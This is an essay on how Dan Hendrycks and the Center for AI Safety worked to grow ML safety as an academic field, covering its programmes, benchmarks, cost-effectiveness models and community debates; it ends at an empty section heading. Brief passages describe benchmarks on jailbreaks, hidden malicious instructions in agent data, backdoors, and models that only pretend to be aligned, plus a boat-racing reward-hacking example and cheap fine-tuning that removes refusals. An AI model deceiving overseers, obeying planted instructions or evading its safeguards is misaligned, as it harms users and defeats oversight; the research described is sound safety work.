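# Dan Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety on growing ML safety as an academic research field

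## The case made in 2021 and 2022 for a larger academic field

AI safety is research on keeping artificial-intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. Few people worked on it professionally in the early 2020s. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the equivalent of about 300 full-time people worked on technical safety research in 2022, and another 100 on non-technical questions. From 2021 Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the field would stay too small if it remained among the groups that had started it. He thought it should grow as an ordinary part of machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data.

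Those circles belonged to two overlapping movements. Effective altruism (EA) tries to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them, and many of its members had concluded that advanced AI posed an existential risk (x-risk), a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential. The rationalist community had grown up around the forum LessWrong, where much early discussion of AI safety took place. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together and spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Funding came largely from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to EA. For instance, it recommended about $1 million for the 2021 class of its *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. Transformer's *The perils of AI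 safety’s insularity* describes the result as an intellectual ecosystem separate from academia that lacked some of academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

Hendrycks came from this network. He went into AI as a student because an adviser who later joined Open Philanthropy suggested it as a way to reduce x-risk. He had also considered becoming a trader and giving away his earnings. He held an Open Philanthropy fellowship during his doctorate. His research was in conventional deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. He created GELU, a mathematical function now common in such networks, and built tests of how well image classifiers work on corrupted or unfamiliar pictures. In 2022 he co-founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit that does safety research and works to enlarge the field. He and Thomas Woodside wrote the 2022 essays that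 developed the argument into a programme.

### How machine-learning research works

The argument depends on the habits of the research community that Hendrycks wanted to recruit. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at a few annual conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and journals matter little. Anonymous reviewers decide which papers get in. Researchers build their reputations through accepted papers and citations, which help them attract students, funding and job offers.

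Researchers coordinate their work through benchmarks, which are standard tests for scoring and comparing methods. For years the best known was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Two groups who have never met can run their methods on it and see whose works better, and they can detect and build on a gain of half a percentage point.

Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that peer review is inconsistent, citing a 2014 NeurIPS experiment in which two separate committees reviewed the same tenth of the submissions. One committee rejected 57 per cent of the papers that the other accepted; random decisions would have produced a figure of 77.5 per cent. Hendrycks and Woodside still thought anonymous review was better than "trial by upvote", because young researchers rarely hear harsh criticism any other way.

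### The 2021 paper and the one-third target

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues defined ML safety research as work to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term risks and rare but severe ones. They argued for starting early, citing an estimate in a report for the US Department of Defense that about 75 per cent of the most critical safety decisions are made early in a system's development. They argued that established software practice would not carry over, because a neural network's behaviour depends on learned numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can fix with a short patch. They also argued that the market would not ensure safety, giving the example of Boeing, which made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors. Two crashes killed 346 people. They wrote that a strong research community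 could make safety methods cheaper to adopt and give regulators ready-made solutions to require.

The paper sorts the open problems into four areas:

- **Robustness** means withstanding hazards, from freak events to deliberate attack. A self-driving car has to cope with a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down.
- **Monitoring** means noticing hazards. It includes detecting unusual inputs, getting models to report their confidence accurately, and finding hidden "backdoors" that an attacker has planted in training.
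- **Alignment** means building models that represent and safely pursue human values that are hard to specify. A program trained on a boat-racing game shows the difficulty: it earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.
- **External safety** means using machine learning to protect the setting in which AI systems operate, for example through better cyber-defence or forecasting tools for governments. A later version of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* has "systemic safety" instead.

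Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, tied these areas to a formula from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication sign stands loosely for interaction. Robustness lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, alignment lowers the hazard that the model itself poses, and systemic safety acts on all three terms. Hendrycks and colleagues had used a wet floor to make the same point. A fan that dries it is external safety, a warning sign that people heed is monitoring, and a young person's ability to survive a fall is robustness. This scheme is attractive to someone trying to recruit academics because it divides the labour. A specialist in image recognition can work on one term without first accepting a theory of how AI might go wrong.

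In an appendix, the authors sketched a possible strategy in four parts. "Force management" means keeping a body of trained people ready to build safety measures into advanced systems and operate those systems safely. "Research" means maintaining a community that identifies future hazards and reduces the cost of safety methods. "Protocols" covers standards and expectations such as red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults before others do. "Partnerships" are alliances among universities, industry and government. Most of this strategy involves building institutions, and very little of it depends on any particular technical idea being right.

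Hendrycks was blunter about the need for more researchers in a comment for issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest for people already in the field. He wrote that the problems needed thousands of researchers, so the main discussions "cannot stay within the confines of the relatively small EA community". He wanted more than a third of the machine-learning research community to work on safety, and the field as a whole to treat AI at least as seriously as engineers treat the safety of nuclear power plants.

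Hendrycks offered no calculation for the figure of a third. He and Woodside later counted 26,381 people who had published as first author at a leading conference between 2016 and 2020. A third of them is nearly 8,800, compared with some 300 full-time technical safety researchers in 2022. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the 300 work in a fairly narrow field, whereas the 2021 paper counts as safety several topics that academics already studied in large numbers. The paper rates adversarial robustness, the defence of models against inputs designed to fool them, among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Part of the growth Hendrycks wanted would therefore come from defining safety more broadly, and the value of that part depends on how closely existing robustness research relates to the worst risks. Hendrycks thought they were closely related, because a system that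 optimises against a learned measure of human approval will search for errors in that measure, much as an attacker searches for errors in a classifier.

Hendrycks planned to attract researchers by offering them interesting problems and trying to make safety work prestigious, rather than "with alignment philosophy arguments". He thought most academics would not take up agendas concerned only with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and that such agendas would not grow fast enough. He also saw little hope of persuading researchers to act on unfamiliar risks if they would not act on existing ones.

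Hendrycks warned that the existing safety community would not grow if its members sneered at people working on problems that mattered in the near term as well as the long term. They would also have to welcome very able researchers who did not post on internet forums or subscribe to effective altruism. He argued that safety needed many small improvements made quickly, which a few "card-carrying x-risk researchers with the purest intentions" could not produce.

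### Pragmatic AI Safety

In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside expanded these remarks into an approach they called Pragmatic AI Safety (PAIS), in a series of posts on forums that the existing community read. They presented it as a complement to current approaches, which they argued were poorly suited to growth. Mathematical work on hypothetical superintelligent systems could not absorb many people because it had no settled problems to give newcomers. Safety work on deep learning at the large companies could absorb them, but it often made AI more capable, so a field of thousands doing it might do more harm than good. PAIS had three pillars meant to avoid both problems: the research precedents of machine learning, a rule against advancing general capabilities, and attention to the social system around the technology.

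They used "precedents" to mean habits with a record of solving technical problems. Researchers break a distant goal into small experimental problems that resemble it, as a bicycle designer might start with tests in a wind tunnel. Many people can then work on these problems in small steps and measure what each step achieves. The community spreads its effort across many topics. Its culture is competitive and unsentimental. Authors have to convince anonymous reviewers, and a researcher's standing depends on a long track record.

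The portfolio mattered to Hendrycks and Woodside because they thought the safety community had already made the mistake of concentrating too heavily on one approach. Until shortly before, it had put a very large share of its effort into reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, while most machine-learning researchers were working on other kinds of deep learning. A small group whose members read the same things and trust the same judges is prone to such errors. A bigger field with many independent centres should be less so, although academic machine learning also has fashions, and Hendrycks and Woodside admitted that some last for years.

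They had another argument for people over ideas, and I find it hard to improve on as a case for field-building.

Machine learning methods go out of date in waves. Language-processing techniques from before 2018 were almost entirely irrelevant by 2022, and someone who cared about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented an algorithm that would still be useful. Datasets, research communities and attitudes to safety survive these changes. Hendrycks and Woodside reasoned that if more people had worked on safety in 2009, there would have been many more professors in the subject by 2022, and they would have been training students.

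Their own figures are hard to reconcile with the call for thousands of researchers. Among papers published in 2016 at the conferences they studied, the top 1 per cent received 52.7 per cent of the citations, and the bottom half received 2.8 per cent. They concluded that most researchers have essentially no impact. If so, recruiting the median researcher achieves little directly. A larger field can still help in two ways. It is more likely to include the few people who matter, and its ordinary researchers, as reviewers, teachers and colleagues, help decide what those few regard as respectable work.

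Hendrycks and Woodside called this second route safety culture, meaning the general attitude to safety within an organisation or field. They took the idea from the study of accidents in complex systems, where analysts now mostly look for contributing factors such as deadlines, budgets, competition and rules rather than a single root cause. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has advised many high-risk industries, called safety culture the most important factor to fix. Machine learning had a poor safety culture in 2022, and Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that many researchers rolled their eyes at the mention of alignment.

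Hendrycks and his coauthors did not think anyone could make safety a norm by asking for it. They thought researchers first had to accept that the risks were real, and needed clear, concrete tasks that would not endanger their careers. Someone therefore had to define the problems, attach metrics to them, and provide funding, workshops and prizes. The wider community could come to expect safety work only after that. Hendrycks and his coauthors called this ordering speculative.

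Hendrycks and Woodside argued that money alone would not attract the leading researchers, who choose problems largely because the problems interest them. They pointed out that Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning, had kept university posts alongside their jobs at Meta and Google, and that a third, Yoshua Bengio, had stayed in academia altogether. Three careers are thin evidence, especially since two of the men took industry jobs, but the claim is modest. Leading researchers also tend to dismiss warnings from outsiders who have contributed little to the field. Anyone who wanted to be heard should therefore keep a high ratio of contributions to complaints, and make contributions that machine-learning researchers would recognise.

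### Capabilities externalities

A field that recruits people through prestige cannot count on their motives, so it needs another way to tell whether their work helps. PAIS proposed measuring capabilities externalities, the general increases in AI ability that safety research causes as a by-product.

One hypothetical example is an image classifier that should also raise an alarm when it receives a kind of picture that wasn't in its training data.

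| | General accuracy | Anomaly-detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76 | 80 |
| Method P | 88 | 84 |
| Method Q | 76 | 84 |

Both methods raise the safety score by 4 points. Suppose that in past models, every 3 points of accuracy came with 1 point of anomaly detection. Method P raised accuracy by 12 points, so the trend alone would account for its 4-point safety gain (4 − 12/3 = 0). Method Q didn't change accuracy, so its full 4-point gain is beyond the trend. A paper on either method could report the same safety result, but only Method Q improved safety by more than ordinary progress would have.

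Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted real ImageNet models and found that more accurate models tended to be better at detecting anomalies, though some methods beat the trend. They asked researchers to report a method's effect on both a safety measure and some correlate of general ability. Hendrycks and Woodside extended the trend line to perfect accuracy and got an anomaly-detection score of only about 88 per cent, on a scale where guessing earns 50. On those data, improving classifiers' accuracy would not be enough to solve anomaly detection.

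The rule counts against training language models on users' preferences, a technique that many safety researchers favoured, because users prefer smarter models. Making models "truthful" combines accuracy, which is a general capability, with calibration and honesty, which Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended targeting instead.

Some researchers objected that studying long-term safety problems requires advancing capabilities, since the problems may appear only in systems that can reason well. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that there were already plenty of neglected and tractable problems to work on, while capabilities research was in no danger of neglect. They said safety researchers could let others build stronger systems and then study them. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that the balance might change if safety progress became impossible without capability gains. The reply works well for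 a doctoral student choosing a topic, but it is weaker for problems that emerge suddenly with scale, which the 2021 paper describes, because it leaves safety researchers dependent on models that other people build and may not share.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also responded to the claim that a well-intentioned laboratory should race to build powerful AI first. They doubted that anyone could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field, and thought the effort would be better spent putting more resources into safety research.

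### Motives inside a field built on other motives

The 2021 paper does not contain the term "AGI", and it barely hints at extinction. Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter that he and his co-authors had kept existential risk implicit, or written "permanent catastrophe", to avoid alienating readers. He then gave the existential-risk reason for each problem in the paper. Hendrycks and Woodside did the same at greater length in 2022, noting that much of the earlier paper's academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk".

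It is fair to question whether this was candid. The explanations were public, but they appeared where alignment researchers would read them and most of the paper's intended readers would not. Still, the reasons the paper gave its intended readers were real ones. A table in the appendix links every problem on the list to some near-term risk as well as to future ones, so a reader indifferent to extinction had good reason to work on any of them. The reticence was also short-lived. Hendrycks and Mazeika put x-risk in a title the next year, and CAIS put extinction at the centre of a public statement in 2023. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) lends some support to the original judgement about the audience. It warns that equating AI safety with existential risk may exclude researchers who are committed to safety but approach it from other directions.

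Keeping researchers' work relevant to x-risk is harder than recruiting them. Someone who joins to improve a benchmark score has no particular reason to stop when the benchmark no longer matters for the worst outcomes. Hendrycks and Woodside warned that research with only an indirect link to x-risk could drift from its original aim, especially if the people doing it did not share that aim, and that even researchers who had begun with it might come to care about the proxy instead. They concluded that researchers and grant-makers motivated by x-risk had to maintain the field and actively keep its work relevant.

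Under that conclusion, the older community would keep a permanent role. The open field would supply many researchers, technical skill and academic standing, while a smaller group with a shared worldview would monitor its direction. In the same essay, Hendrycks and Woodside gave EA community-building as an example of valuable indirect work, without which certain problems would have far less money and fewer people working on them. They wanted most safety researchers to need no connection with EA, while people who had one, including Hendrycks, continued to choose many of the problems and fund much of the work. Their means of steering the field were those they had already listed as the foundations of a safety culture. CAIS began to provide these in 2022, in the form of courses, workshops, prizes, benchmarks and free computing.

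## Courses, workshops, prizes, benchmarks and free computing from 2022

CAIS set up separate programmes to meet the different needs of students and professors. An undergraduate who wanted to work on ML safety in 2022 mostly needed teaching, while a professor in another branch of machine learning needed a reason to change topic, somewhere to present results and often expensive hardware.

### Courses and a textbook

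Hendrycks's online course in ML safety teaches the subject as a branch of machine learning. It starts with the methods engineers use to analyse accidents, then covers the four areas of the 2021 paper, and discusses existential risk mainly near the end. Much of the course is ordinary technical material, such as how to train a classifier against adversarial inputs or check whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

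Students need to know some deep learning to follow Hendrycks's lectures. In May 2022 CAIS advertised a summer programme for undergraduates in a LessWrong post, *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*. The programme used public course material on machine learning from MIT and on deep learning from the University of Michigan, New York University and the company Hugging Face before moving on to Hendrycks's lectures. Anyone could study most of this material alone for free, but CAIS added supervision, deadlines and a stipend.

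ML Safety Scholars ran for ten weeks. Students did programming assignments, sat a final exam and summarised research papers, naming a strength and a weakness of each. Woodside reported in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that 63 students graduated and 41 dropped out. Of those who dropped out, eight had plagiarised and some had assumed CAIS was exaggerating when it asked for 30 to 40 hours a week. Most graduates said they would not have taken part without the stipend.

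Forty-four of the 63 graduates said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made the problem seem less important. Graduates had to complete the survey to receive their final stipend payment from CAIS, and dropouts did not take it. Woodside thought the real test would be what graduates went on to do, and planned to ask them about that the following spring.

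According to the retrospective, 90 per cent of the graduates had already had some contact with EA or AI safety, and two-thirds had read a book on AI safety. CAIS was therefore giving technical training mainly to people the older community had already reached. That is useful, and perhaps to be expected from an advertisement on LessWrong, but Hendrycks had called for recruiting outsiders.

CAIS later replaced the summer programme with Intro to ML Safety, in which groups take the online course with mentors and discussion sessions. Two groups in 2023 included about 100 students, researchers and industry engineers, according to CAIS's year-in-review newsletter, *AISN #28* (2023).

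Taylor & Francis published the textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, in December 2024. It draws on safety engineering, economics and philosophy, and is meant for professors and professionals outside machine learning, who had no comprehensive introduction to read or teach from. CAIS built an online course around the book, which 240 people took (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #45*, 2024). By November 2026, the CAIS home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, put the number trained at more than 1,000, and CAIS had added an introductory course with the online-teaching company Coursera. Because its intended readers work outside machine learning, the book probably enlarges the audience for safety research more than the supply of researchers.

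### Workshops, socials and a philosophy fellowship

A conference workshop is a small event with its own call for papers and usually lighter review than the main programme. Researchers can present safety work there, and curious conference attendees can drop in. CAIS held an ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS in 2022 and budgeted about $100,000 for awards. Some of the money went to researchers who had added an analysis of existential risk to the appendix of their paper, which gave conventional researchers a fairly direct financial incentive to think about the subject without making it a condition of entry.

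The 2024 NeurIPS workshop was about the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. The organisers accepted 34 of 51 submissions, or two-thirds, so the number of accepted papers is better evidence of interest than of quality.

CAIS also helped organise informal socials for researchers. About 300 people attended each of the two it held in 2023, at ICML and NeurIPS, and it estimated that more than 200 attended its socials at ICML and ICLR in 2024. These figures include both newcomers and people who already worked on ML safety, so they are weak evidence of how many people the socials drew into the field.

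In 2023 CAIS tried a similar approach in philosophy, because some questions about AI safety are conceptual. It hosted a dozen academic philosophers for seven months, and they wrote 21 papers on subjects such as power-seeking AI and the moral status of AI agents. The fellows also organised workshops at philosophy conferences and, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) lists a grant of $1,433,000 that paid for the fellowship, a robustness workshop and prizes at NeurIPS 2022.

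The special issue may have done more to build the field than the fellows' own papers. It received over 30 submissions, well above the number of fellows, and gave philosophers with no connection to CAIS a conventional academic reason to write about AI safety.

CAIS ran smaller meetings for other disciplines. Twenty legal academics, policy researchers and policymakers met for three days in 2023 to discuss law and AI safety, and some of them later founded a consortium of legal academics. A 2024 workshop on governing computing hardware had 20 participants, including 14 professors who specialised in hardware security.

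### Prizes and SafeBench

CAIS offered prizes to draw researchers to problems they might otherwise pass over. Its first competitions, in 2022, were narrow. In one at NeurIPS, entrants tried to detect trojans, also called backdoors. At ECCV, a computer-vision conference, CAIS gave three best-paper awards for work on attacks other than the tiny image changes that robustness researchers usually studied. The trojan competition returned in 2023 with a new track on red teaming language models, and more than 125 teams made over 3,400 submissions.

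SafeBench was a broader competition, in which CAIS offered $250,000 for new benchmarks in robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications rather than setting a task itself. Other researchers could keep working on a successful benchmark after the prizes had been awarded. The announcement, *$250K in Prizes*, gave entrants from March 2024 to February 2025 to submit their work. By the end of 2024, 120 researchers had registered, and CAIS eventually received nearly 100 submissions. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be and how easy it was to score. CAIS announced eight winners in *AI Safety Newsletter #53* in 2025.

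| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Whether language models can solve 40 professional-level hacking exercises |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether agents using outside tools can resist malicious instructions hidden in the data they read |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | How language models respond to many kinds of backdoor attack |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Whether agents can exploit 40 known critical flaws in web applications |
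| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether tricks that defeat text models' safeguards also work on models that take images |
| Poser | $20,000 | Whether an overseer can spot deceptive models from their internal workings alone |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | What language models know about themselves and their circumstances |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Whether language models can find and correct errors in biological laboratory protocols |

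Several of these benchmarks differ from ImageNet, where everyone wanted scores to rise. A model that scores higher on Cybench or CVE-Bench is better at hacking. Developers and governments can use these benchmarks to see when a model has become dangerous, but researchers cannot make AI safer by competing for the top score. BioLP-bench has a similar difficulty, since it measures a skill useful in both medicine and weapons work. Poser is closer to ImageNet. It contains 324 pairs of models, each with one that is consistently aligned and one that only pretends to be, and a method that tells them apart more often improves monitoring.

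It is hard to know how many of the winning benchmarks would have been built without the prize. Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition* says that the company and ETH Zurich released AgentDojo in 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS that year, before CAIS had judged the entries. Cybench came from two established Stanford research centres, under three professors, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. The competition opened in March 2024, so either team could have had it in mind, but both were well placed to do the work anyway. A prize that mainly rewards finished research is less useful than one that leads to new research, though it can still draw attention to good benchmarks and show younger researchers that building them brings recognition.

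### HarmBench and WMDP

CAIS also built its own benchmarks, including HarmBench (2024), a standard framework for automated red teaming, in which software searches for prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests. It lets researchers compare attacks or defences on the same requests. The project also produced an adversarial training method, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to refuse them. CAIS reported that this method outperformed earlier defences.

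The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), also from 2024, measures a model's knowledge rather than its compliance with requests. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge, so a high score suggests that a model could help someone who wanted to cause harm. Researchers can also use the benchmark to test whether they have removed such knowledge. A model might refuse every request in HarmBench and still score highly on WMDP, and anyone who got around its refusals could then access that knowledge.

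ICML accepted both papers. The Center for AI Safety reported that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, relied on HarmBench when they examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly evaluated the upgraded version of that model before its release in October 2024, and the US institute's work included testing its safeguards. Both institutes and Anthropic have used Cybench in a similar way. For a field-building programme, such use is stronger evidence than a citation because people with a practical decision to inform found the tool worth running, though it doesn't show how much the results changed the decision.

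### The compute cluster

Experiments on large language models need specialised chips that few university groups can afford. Without them, academics can work only on small models, or on what a company lets them do through its public interface. In February 2023 CAIS began giving safety researchers free use of a cluster of linked machines, with staff to support users. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* describes the cluster as having 256 Nvidia A100 chips.

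Applicants to use the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) compute cluster needed a project on the safety of machine-learning systems. CAIS pointed them to the problems in the 2021 paper but would consider others if applicants could justify their relevance. Capacity also limited admission. The application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was primarily for professors and at one point carried a notice that CAIS was taking no applications. At another point, CAIS accepted new outside users only if they held a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder that also sponsored SafeBench. The users CAIS names include professors at Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge, ETH Zurich and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. Of all the programmes, this one seems to have reached furthest into ordinary academic machine learning.

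| | November 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers supported | about 200 | about 350 |
| Papers produced, cumulative | 32 | 109 |
| Citations | not given | over 4,000 |

Seventy-seven of the 109 papers came in 2024. The papers averaged roughly 37 citations each, though that figure could mislead if a few papers received most of the citations, as Hendrycks and Woodside had found for the field as a whole. Some of the best-known papers were also partly CAIS's own work. For example, Hendrycks co-authored DecodingTrust, a study of the trustworthiness of GPT models that won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023.

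In 2023, CAIS asked users of its cluster whether they could have done their work without it. Seventy per cent of the laboratories that replied said their project would not have been possible in its current scope, and the other 30 per cent said the cluster had significantly sped up their work. This is better evidence than CAIS has for most of its programmes, but it comes from people who were receiving something valuable for free, and CAIS did not give the number of replies. Some projects that were impossible "in their current scope" might also have been possible on a smaller scale. The cluster probably made many papers larger or earlier, and made some possible that could not have been written otherwise, but the count of 109 papers does not show how many fall into each group.

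The count also doesn't show how much the papers reduced risk, because every paper counts equally. One supported project developed ways to detect Android malware, which qualifies as safety under the broad 2021 definition but has no obvious bearing on loss of control over AI. Another found that a language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. A third showed that a few hundred dollars of further training could bring the refusal rate of Meta's Llama 2 on harmful requests below 1 per cent. That result gave policymakers a reason to worry about the public release of model weights, but it also showed attackers what was feasible.

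### What CAIS still offered in late 2026

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* listed the compute cluster, SafeBench, and the textbook and its course as active. It also listed a three-month fellowship on the effects of advanced AI on society and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from experts in many fields. Listing SafeBench as active is odd, because CAIS had announced the winners the year before. Humanity's Last Exam measures general ability, which CAIS considers necessary for oversight, so it is only indirectly a safety benchmark.

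CAIS listed the Intro to ML Safety course, a monthly newsletter and $2,000 student scholarships separately, as educational resources. Its past projects included the philosophy fellowship, the 2022 NeurIPS workshop and the 2022 competitions. Most of the work CAIS had stopped consisted of one-off efforts to bring researchers together. The longer-lasting resources remained, and a growing share of the active list was for people outside machine learning.

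### The 2023 cost-effectiveness models

In 2023, CAIS commissioned models to compare programmes of this kind. The models measure research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines one QARY as a year of work, or 2,000 hours, by a research scientist of average ability in the machine-learning community, working now, at peak productivity, on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Other work counts for more or less. For example, a professor's hour counts as ten of a scientist's hours, and an engineer's or doctoral student's hour counts as a tenth of one.

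For one participant over a 60-year career, the formula is:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

The modellers calculated QARYs with and without a programme, and took the difference as the benefit. For ML Safety Scholars, they began with a simple case in which each student has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist, starts work in two years and continues for 58 years. They assumed that the student would work on adversarial robustness after the programme and on something irrelevant to safety without it. The benefit is then 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student. For a budget of $330,000, this gave a total of 64 QARYs, which implies about 55 students. The modellers then replaced the simple assumptions in stages.

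| Assumptions included | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Budget and number of students | 64 | 190 |
| Plus career prospects and the weight of each job | 90 | 270 |
| Plus ability and relevance of research | 340 | 1,000 |
| Plus productivity, leaving AI and time discounting | 6.4 | 19 |

The last step cut the benefit by a factor of about 50, largely because undergraduates take years to become researchers and the modellers valued research 20 per cent less for each year of delay. At that rate, work done eight years from now counts for about 17 per cent as much as work done today. The final estimate is a cost of about $52,000 per QARY, with each of the 55 students adding the equivalent of roughly six weeks of standard research.

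By the same method, $2,000 scholarships for students who had found a research mentor produced 340 QARYs per million dollars, and a well-funded safety group at a leading university produced 140. Such groups are a typical form of community-building, so by CAIS's own model, that approach was about seven times as cost-effective as the center's undergraduate course. I would not rely on the ratio, because the group was a composite of several real ones and the course had already closed. But it does suggest that the distinction between field-building and community-building was a poor guide to the cost-effectiveness of student programs.

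Relevance is the most fragile assumption. Discounting greatly changed the totals but affected the student programmes in broadly similar ways, whereas different assumptions about relevance can change their ranking. The modellers thought a programme's estimated benefit could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of which research matters. They described most of their inputs as second-hand guesses made "following a short moment of thought", later adjusted for consistency. ML Safety Scholars scored poorly mainly because the modellers thought it changed the relevance of its students' later research relatively little, which is at least consistent with how many of those students already knew about AI safety.

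Among the programs for professionals, the modellers estimated that a NeurIPS social costing $5,200 produced 150 QARYs, or 29,000 per million dollars, compared with 3,300 for the NeurIPS workshop and 390 for the trojan competition. A reader who examined the code calculated that this was about half a QARY per attendee, and found it surprising. The estimate is a guess that depends on many professors attending, each with a weight of ten, and on a slight shift in their research lasting for years.

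The modellers estimated the size of that shift by asking people who ran such programmes what they believed, and acknowledged that this method was not robust. They recommended comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group.

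## Replies from community-builders and other critics

Most of the arguments that count against Hendrycks's approach come from debates about how to fund student groups, whether to bother with conferences, or who should have influence over AI. Few were replies to him, and they don't divide simply into support and opposition. For example, someone can want to recruit students straight into AI safety and still think a university is a bad place to work on it, and a professor with no interest in EA can share the founders' views about AI risk.

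### Recruiting through EA or through AI safety

For years many people came to AI safety through effective altruism (EA) groups. A student might join to discuss charity, hear about existential risk some months later and change career. By 2023 a few universities had separate groups for EA and AI safety, so organisers could compare the two.

*AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* ("CB" is community-building) draws on the experience of an organiser who ran EA and x-risk groups at Stanford, then helped set up an AI alignment group at MIT. With similar publicity, the AI safety programmes at MIT received about five times as many applications as the EA ones, and the ratio was even higher among applicants with relevant backgrounds. Around two dozen students with competition medals or significant research experience took part in the alignment programmes, but very few of them took part in the EA programmes.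 The organiser thought the pattern was roughly the same at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with somewhat lower ratios. Graduate students and professors also engaged more with the AI safety groups, which the organiser attributed to their technical content. Hendrycks had predicted much the same about academics.

The organiser also agreed with Hendrycks that many people working full-time on AI risk did not seem to be driven mainly by impartial altruism, so recruiters did not need to insist on it. But the organiser thought those running a group still needed to care a great deal about x-risk, or the group would lose its sense of priorities.

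Applications are an early and rather weak sign of success. The organiser admitted that AI safety groups were too young to have a track record, and that a strong ethical commitment might affect whether people stay. Recruits might also end up making AI more capable. Several commenters knew people who had come through AI safety groups and then taken, or applied for, jobs in capabilities. One guessed that the groups produced one capabilities researcher for every 20 safety researchers. Another thought the true ratio was probably worse, but nobody had data on it.

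*Why EA Community building* argues for keeping EA groups alongside the new ones. It cites a 2020 survey of effective altruists and longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) in which 42 per cent of respondents mentioned local groups. It also argues that the question of how to do the most good attracts some talented people whom AI safety would not, and that if the risks from AI do not appear in the way EAs expect, a network of people who care about EA ideas will remain. These points are reasonable, but the post also concedes a good deal to Hendrycks. It suggests that work on the most pressing problems might go better if EAs were not a "super-majority", because they trust one another too readily and take outsiders' ideas less seriously than they should.

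A commenter on that post argued that people who work among colleagues with very different values need friends who share their own, or they gradually give up on what they came to do. This may be the best argument for community in the exchange. Hendrycks and Woodside had the same worry, that researchers who start out caring about x-risk end up caring about a benchmark instead. A conference social once or twice a year is unlikely to do much to prevent this.

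Tom Barnes came closest to Hendrycks's position from inside EA. In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, which he called rough speculation, he proposed that AI safety should grow in the AI and machine-learning communities while EA grew in other causes, with global health as the model. One reply noted that EA spent about $400 million on global health and development in 2021, while the world spent nearly $70 billion on development assistance for health alone. EA's share was well under 1 per cent, so a malaria specialist who tires of EA has many other places to work. AI safety had grown up inside EA and offered fewer alternatives.

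Barnes's supporters were often thinking of EA's interests rather than AI safety's. They feared that AI would come to dominate the movement and drive away people who worked on poverty or animal welfare. Others wanted more overlap, for example so that people who had worked on animal welfare could ask what advanced AI would mean for other species.

The fullest outcome data on the community-builders' side come from a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. It asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team had funded. A quarter named a university group, a fifth named the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, and 12 per cent named EA conferences. One success story is Apollo Research, a safety organisation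 whose founder, Marius Hobbhahn, thinks it would not exist without MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors.

These figures make it hard to argue that community-building achieved little, but they should be discounted somewhat. Coefficient Giving found some respondents through the organisations it was asking about, and respondents knew that Coefficient Giving was running the survey. The answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when EA was a main route into the field, so they can't show how many people would have entered by a different route. Coefficient Giving's staff now think newcomers more commonly encounter AI safety before EA. They still want far more capacity-building, and their team gave away over $150 million in 2025.

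### Inside or outside academia

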